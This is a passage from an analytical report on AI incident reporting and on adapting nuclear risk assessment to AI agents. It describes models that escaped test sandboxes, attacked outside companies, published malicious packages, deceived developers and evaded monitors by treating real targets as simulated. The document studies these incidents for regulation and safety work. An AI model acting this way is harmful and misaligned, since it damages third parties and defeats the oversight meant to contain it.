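None of the laws requires a company to include the number of tasks, tests or hours of operation with its incident reports, so a regulator could not tell whether the rate of incidents had risen or fallen. If developers disclosed five intrusions in one year and ten in the next, the rate per task would have doubled if their agents carried out the same number of tasks in both years, but fallen by a third if they carried out three times as many in the second.

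The right unit of exposure is also unclear. A reactor-year means much the same thing at most plants, but an agent's task can take a minute or several days. An agent that can only read files has fewer ways to cause damage than one with internet access and passwords. A useful count would have to separate at least these cases, as aviation analysts separate takeoffs and landings from hours at cruising altitude.

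The number of incidents is also hard to define. Anthropic's model submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, which could count as one incident, two or 20. The range is wider for the Hugging Face attack. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Counting by agent gives about 700 events and a rate of 58 percent, while counting by test gives one event, and the rate can't be calculated until OpenAI says how many similar tests ended normally. The agents also exchanged messages, so treating them as 1,200 independent trials would greatly overstate the evidence.

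The number of recorded incidents also depends on detection. It will jump if several companies search their old logs after a well-known incident, as the number of recorded errors by American air traffic controllers did once a computer began logging them.

The last gap is independent investigation. METR could examine the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI agreed. GovAI, a research organization, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but were too limited to answer some important questions. It adds that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation either. Without one, the company whose agents caused an incident also decides which failures to describe, and it may not know about all of them.

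Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that companies must publish redacted copies. These audits may show whether a company has working procedures for handling incidents. But they cover the act's section on safety frameworks and disclosures, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could approve the procedures without reconstructing any incident.

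### A test with a denominator

Controlled tests avoid some of these problems because the tester knows how many times the system ran. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported in August 2026 that the unwanted behavior appeared in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval is about 4% to 15%.

No incident database can provide such a figure. Repeated testing also allows comparisons. If the institute added a safeguard, ran the test another 122 times and saw the behavior only twice, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time. Routine tests of backup pumps serve the same purpose in a nuclear risk model.

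The 8.2 percent figure applies only to the model, tasks and safeguards in the test. Applying it to a million ordinary uses would predict 82,000 such events, but that estimate is valid only if people ordinarily give the model similar tasks under similar conditions. Testers usually choose situations where they expect trouble. They also count only the behavior they decided to look for, so tests cannot replace incident reports for finding unexpected behavior. In the visa forms case, for example, the model did something outside the planned exercise.

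### Proposals and objections

Some proposed laws would require companies to report near misses. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a federal bill called FRONTIER that would give companies 72 hours to report any of four kinds of event, three of which don't require harm to have occurred. Congress had not passed any of the bills on AI incident reporting by late November, according to a summary of an analysis by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. New York may be able to require more without a new law, because its new office can add duties by rule, such as follow-up reports after an incident, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes legislation.

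The main argument for secrecy is that a detailed report could help an attacker. California's legislature gave this reason for its exemption, adding that disclosure might compromise the response to an incident. The risk of helping an attacker is a good reason to withhold the description of an unfixed weakness, but a much weaker reason to withhold how many tests a company ran, how many went wrong and which general type of barrier failed. Aviation reporting programs have for decades published pilots' accounts with identifying details removed.

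Companies may also fear that a report will be used against them in court or by a regulator. SB 53 protects certain employees who warn of serious dangers, but it gives companies no protection for reporting. The Institute for Law & AI writes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that the consequences of the reports are unclear. Aviation addressed this fear by giving limited immunity to people who report honest mistakes. Extending that immunity to an AI company whose agents had broken into someone else's computers would be harder, because the victim has its own claim. Limiting immunity to events with no outside victim would avoid that conflict and still cover many near misses.

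The objection about burden is partly about the number of reports. Agents may take small unintended actions very often, and a rule that covered all of them would make the serious ones hard to find. It could also discourage monitoring, since a company that watches its agents closely would have more to report than one that does not. The nuclear rule avoids a similar excess of reports by exempting many single failures, but the exemption also hides some combinations of faults.

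A regulator could instead ask for two kinds of report. Companies would describe each event in which an agent got past a barrier meant to contain it, even if no one was harmed. They would report lesser events only as totals, along with the number of runs in which those events could have occurred. The totals would add little work for a company that already logs its agents' actions. A company that monitored more closely could also show that it had found more events because it had checked more runs.

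## Whether an AI incident can be given a probability of catastrophe

Even with full reports and a count of normal runs, an analyst would still have to estimate how close each AI incident came to a catastrophe. The nuclear program does this by defining an end state, listing the barriers, giving each a failure probability, allowing for shared causes and adding up the results. One of the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 is a good case for trying these steps on AI, because Anthropic published a detailed assessment of it in September.

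An internal research model was doing a hacking exercise in which it had to find secret information on a target machine. The model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. After 24 hours the target machine shut down automatically. The model searched for it, reached the public internet and tested whether that internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. It attacked neighboring machines, broke into one belonging to an unrelated company, downloaded files and installed a remote-control script. Later it found the name of a real company, declared the company outside the exercise and stopped the attack.

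### Choosing an end state

Core damage works well as an end state because it is a physical condition inside the plant and comes before any harm to the public. AI has no agreed equivalent. If the end state is unauthorized access to another company's computers, the research model had already reached it, and the incident gets a probability of 1. If the end state is harm above California's threshold for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths, the event tree must cover everything else that had to go wrong after the break-in to cause that harm. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional risk assessment often concentrates on technical failures, while an assessment of AI also has to follow the harm through society. The branches that follow harm through society are the hardest to estimate.

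An intermediate end state might be more practical, such as an agent acting on outside systems when its developer can no longer stop it. A company could usually tell from its records whether this had happened. The score would not measure how often such a loss of control leads to a catastrophe, just as the probability of core damage does not measure how often radioactivity escapes.

### Three barriers and a wide range

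Suppose the analyst chooses the California threshold. Once an agent has escaped its test network, three barriers might remain:

1. The model recognizes that its target is real and stops.
2. A monitoring system detects the attack and halts the run.
3. The organizations under attack contain the damage before it reaches the threshold.

A nuclear analyst would take the failure probabilities from years of pump and generator tests. There is little evidence for these three barriers, so suppose each probability could lie anywhere between 0.02 and 0.5. The second column of the table gives the product of the three probabilities, assuming the barriers fail independently. The third adds a shared cause that defeats all three in 1 incident in 100, but keeps each barrier's own failure probability the same.

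| Each barrier fails | All three fail, if independent | All three fail, with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.13 |

Without the shared cause, the results range from 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.125, a factor of more than 15,000. The lowest is below the threshold, as the Waterford transformer fire was. The highest would rank third on the NRC's list of significant precursors, after the Browns Ferry fire and Rancho Seco. The incident is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the analyst's assumptions.

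The extremes are unlikely if the three errors are unrelated. If every value in the range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90 percent of the results lie between 7 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.015. That is still a 200-fold range, compared with about 40-fold for the main part of the relief valve score at South Texas. The range also depends on using a logarithmic scale, and the analyst has no evidence for that choice either.

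### Causes that defeat several barriers

The shared cause raises the lowest score by a factor of more than 1,000 and barely changes the highest. Cutting each barrier's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.02 lowers the score by a factor of 125 if the barriers are independent, but by only 7 percent with the shared cause.

Anthropic found such a cause in another of its breaches. Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the record of the incident, it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the same reasoning led it to treat the targets as unreal. It flagged about 50 percent when the reasoning was removed. One error had therefore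 disabled the first two barriers in the tree. Other monitors did better, including a new one built to block escapes from test environments, so a company can reduce this dependence between barriers by using monitors that don't rely on the model's own account.

Copies of one model can also fail together. In the third breach, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. It made this mistake in four separate runs. Copies of a model start out identical, without even the differences in age, wear and maintenance found between two diesel generators of the same design.

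Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking something. If the copies act independently, the chance of at least one attack is 63 percent, but there is almost no chance of more than a handful. If they all respond to the same trigger, there is a 99.9 percent chance of no attack and a 0.1 percent chance of 1,000 at once. The expected number of attacks is one in both cases. An incident record would probably contain a few attacks in the first case and none in the second, although the second is more dangerous if a catastrophe requires many agents acting together.

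### Rerunning an incident

AI analysts have one large advantage over nuclear analysts. An AI developer with a record of an incident can restart the model from almost any point in it and let it continue many times, whereas nuclear analysts cannot rerun the Browns Ferry fire to see how often the crew would have prevented core damage.

Rerunning the model supplies a figure that the nuclear method has to take from other evidence. When a barrier worked, the NRC's analysts still use its ordinary chance of failing. For the research model, that barrier was its decision to stop when it recognized a real company. Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, and it stopped in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. The barrier's chance of failing over those ten actions was therefore about 94.5 percent, well above the assumed range of 0.02 to 0.5. If this figure replaces the first assumption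 and the barriers are still treated as independent, the score runs from about 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.24. The range narrows from 15,000-fold to 625-fold, and its lower end is nearly 50 times higher.

Ten actions are a small part of a run of more than 1,300. If the model had an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping in each further block of ten, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions and 94 percent within 500. If the outcomes of the blocks are strongly correlated, most runs might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, so the barrier's failure probability over a whole run could be small or close to 1.

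Analysts can also edit the record before rerunning it, which shows what a barrier depends on.

| Model | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Research model | None | Stopped in 5.5% of reruns |
| Research model | Fictional name in place of the real company's | Stopped in 0% |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted on the real target in 69% |
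| Opus 4.7 | Registration record showing a years-old business | Acted on it in 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the target that access was not permitted | Acted on it in 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Instruction from the operator that access was prohibited | Acted on it in 0% |

The research model stopped only when it had evidence that the target was real. Such evidence made almost no difference to Opus 4.7, but evidence that it lacked permission did make a difference. A safeguard that helped with one model might therefore do nothing for the other. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 percent if it came three turns earlier. An event tree that gave "the operator's instructions" a single failure probability would leave out this effect of timing.

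These reruns start partway through a run that had already gone wrong, which may make further bad behavior more likely. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems. AI graders classified most of the results, and Anthropic is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate. Rerunning one incident 10,000 times would give a precise rate of bad behavior in that situation, but would not show how often similar situations arise.

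### What a rate of 29.2 percent measures

Testers can also build a new scenario and run it from the beginning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes. In a simulated security test, the model sometimes went beyond its assigned targets and carried out a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people install. It created fake identities, deceived developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. The model did all of this without being asked. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none.

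These percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs of each model. If those are the real counts, the 95% intervals are about 17 to 44 percent and 1 to 17 percent. If GPT-5.5 made no attacks in 48 runs, the 3/N rule would put the upper limit on its attack rate at about 6 percent.

Like the 8.2 percent that AISI reported in August, the 29.2 percent applies only to the conditions of the test, which AISI ran with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. It can supply the conditional probability for one branch of a tree. Estimating an accident frequency would also require knowing how often real users create such a situation, how often the filters miss the attack, how often it works on real software projects, and how often a successful attack becomes a catastrophe. If users set 1,000 comparable tasks a year and the filters missed 1 attack in 50, about six attacks a year would get through,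 but neither the 1,000 nor the 1 in 50 comes from the test.

The rate also fell when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, though the model still occasionally completed attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes treated as approval. A person who answered "no" would have been an additional barrier.

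AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. Unlike a diesel generator under test, a model may change its behavior when it detects signs of a simulation. The direction of the error is hard to predict, since a model might behave better under observation or might attack because nothing in a simulation is real. Anthropic built its own simulated version of the breaches, with an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, which suggests that the rates are too high for real settings. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way on the real internet, so an analyst can't discard those runs for that reason alone.

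Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions in its evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one simulation, Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or about 1 in 1,600, compared with 73 flags for Sol. AISI found Astra more than four times as likely as Sol to complete an attack. These results are compatible because one test covered a broad range of tasks and the other used a single scenario chosen to bring out a known problem. They show that a model has no general failure rate that an analyst could assign to an event-tree branch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability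 across settings.

### Failure data that go out of date

The NRC can use decades of experience with pumps because pumps change slowly, whereas AI models are replaced within months. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses, and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

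An analyst who had tested the network only against the older model would have given this barrier a failure probability near zero. Twelve successes in 12 attempts put that probability above 78 percent at the 95% confidence level. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons not to apply that figure to a real company. The network was small, no security staff responded to the attacks, and a routing mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless advised organizations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

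A newer model can be less dangerous than its predecessor. In Anthropic's simulations of tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in none. A failure rate measured on an older model can therefore be too high or too low for a newer one. Repeating the tests for each new model would fix this, and many of the tests are affordable. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168.

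Human misuse requires a separate event tree. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using a model and a model taking unauthorized action on its own. Attackers look for the weakest barrier and try again when they fail, whereas a nuclear plant's chance of losing outside power does not depend on how weak its backup generator is. If a safeguard blocks 99 of 100 harmful requests, 100 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The number of attempts depends on how many people want to cause harm and what they think they can achieve. Past incidents are a poor guide to either after a more capable model comes out.

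### Bands instead of point estimates

Wisakanto and colleagues designed their method for cases without precise failure rates. They argue that analysts cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, as they can a power system. A model may also fail in a way that no one has diagrammed. To reduce the chance of overlooking a hazard, assessors start from a list of the model's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting. They trace how each item could lead to harm, then place the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

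Probability bands represent the uncertainty better than a figure such as 0.037 that nobody can defend, but they do not remove it. If each of three barriers has a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The written assumptions may be more useful than the result, because a second analyst can see which one to dispute. For the same reason, the early nuclear estimates became easier to debate once both sides had published their probabilities for Browns Ferry.

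### Forecasting rare outputs

A developer may test a model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to answer billions, so an output that never appears in testing may still appear in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more precise method for this part of the calculation, extrapolating from the test requests to the much larger number the model will answer after release.

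They begin by measuring, for each test request, the probability p that the model produces the harmful output. This can be far below 1 percent and still measurable, because the researchers can read the probability of a given text from the model itself instead of waiting for the text to appear. They convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

For the requests with the highest scores, extreme value theory suggests a straight-line relationship. If 1 request in n has a score above ψ, then:

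log(1/n) = aψ + b

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then use the line to find the score that only 1 request in a much larger number would exceed. On this line, the exponent of the probability shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1 request in 100 produces the harmful output with a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 with a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the researchers assume it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in n.

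| Riskiest request in | Exponent | Probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.8 | about 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and 86 percent of the time when they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler curve fitted to all the scores.

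This is a better test than most precursor estimates get, because the researchers could check the forecasts against the full set of requests. The method has the same weakness as extrapolating from near misses between aircraft. It also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, which will not hold if attackers change their approach after each refusal. It forecasts only whether a model will produce an output, which is the start of an event tree. A long run like the research model's, with more than 1,300 actions and replies from outside systems, is much harder to forecast.

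Earlier work dealt with a narrower problem. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) tried to estimate how often a small model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) would be one particular token, across random inputs of a given kind. If the probability is 1 in a billion, an analyst would need about a billion random inputs to see that token once. One group of methods searches for inputs that make the token more likely, then corrects the estimate for that search. Another extrapolates from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The search methods had smaller errors on average. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a new activation-based method to the same problem, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Such methods could one day estimate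 the probability of failures too rare to appear in reruns, but both papers deal with the choice of a single token, which is much simpler than a decision to attack a company.

### Adding incidents up

The last step in the nuclear method is to add the scores and divide by the exposure. Anthropic has published figures that an analyst might use for this. It found the three breaches, which involved six runs, by searching about 141,000 records of security tests in which a model might have had internet access. That search missed some records, and a later one found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned 481 million records of all kinds and found nothing else as serious.

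Six runs in 141,000 is a rate of 1 in 23,500, and seven in 481 million is 1 in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added records came from tasks in which a breach was much less likely or impossible. All four incidents took place in tests built by the same outside partner, so they are not independent evidence of how often breaches occur. With so few events and such uncertain scores, most of the total would come from whichever incident the analyst happened to score highest, even without the double counting that affected the nuclear sums.

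### Letting incidents guide regulation

A regulator could act on incidents without giving them a probability. AISI concluded from its simulations that information about earlier incidents is valuable for assessing new models, and Anthropic called the events of the summer "valuable warning shots". Unlike an argument about a hypothetical model, an incident shows that a barrier can fail under real conditions. It may also point to a remedy that is worth adopting at almost any probability of catastrophe. Anthropic believes that its breaches would not have happened if the tests had been properly isolated from the internet, and a regulator could require such isolation without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹.

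The breaches had precursors. Anthropic had already reported milder cases in which its models explained away evidence or took reckless steps to finish a task. In one, Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' credentials. The company still did not expect anything so severe, partly because it had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. This history supports the use of incident evidence, but it also shows how easily a developer can record a warning without recognizing what it could lead to, as the NRC did with Davis-Besse. A regulator that responds only to past incidents may also end up with rules that cover only the particular failures of 2026.

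### Disasters without precursors

The opposing argument is that the worst outcomes may come without warning. AISI says assessing a model fully means finding failures that earlier models never showed, and calls this an urgent and open problem. AISI described the behavior in an earlier incident in its own testing as "possible, sustained, and new", according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. A catastrophe might follow a path missing from every event tree, as the flooding of the generators at Fukushima did.

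Unlike reactors, AI models may become better at hiding their actions, and the number of reported incidents could then fall as the danger rises. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so those incidents provide no evidence about how often it would catch a model that hid its actions.

The argument is a good reason not to be reassured by a quiet year, but a weaker reason to ignore the incidents that do occur, because a program that warns of only some kinds of disaster is still worth having. The argument is also hard to test, because no AI catastrophe has yet occurred that could show whether warnings come first, and people who expect no warning can assign any number of minor incidents to a different category. It does support taking precautions that work even against unforeseen failures, such as limiting what an agent can access.

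### Ranking incidents

Scores can be used more modestly to decide which incidents deserve attention first. Some rankings hold even when the probabilities are unknown. Suppose one incident got past both the model's own restraint and the monitor, leaving only the outside defenders, while another got past the model's restraint but was stopped by the monitor. If the barriers are independent and otherwise the same in both cases, the first score equals the second divided by the monitor's failure probability. With the earlier range of 0.02 to 0.5 for that probability, the first incident is between 2 and 50 times as serious, so it ranks higher whatever the true value is.

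Incidents are harder to rank when different barriers failed. Suppose that in a third incident the monitor missed the attack but the model stopped itself. Whether this was worse than the incident that the monitor stopped depends on which barrier was more likely to fail, which reruns can help to estimate. The research model's decision to stop looked reassuring until Anthropic found that it happened in only about 1 rerun in 18. An incident stopped by a monitor that reliably halts such attacks would be less serious than that one, even though the attack ended in both.

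Ranking incidents still requires a common end state, and the ranking becomes doubtful when incidents come from companies with different monitors or involve targets with different defenses. A ranking also doesn't measure total risk. A regulator with three investigators could use it to choose their first cases, but not to tell whether three investigators were enough.
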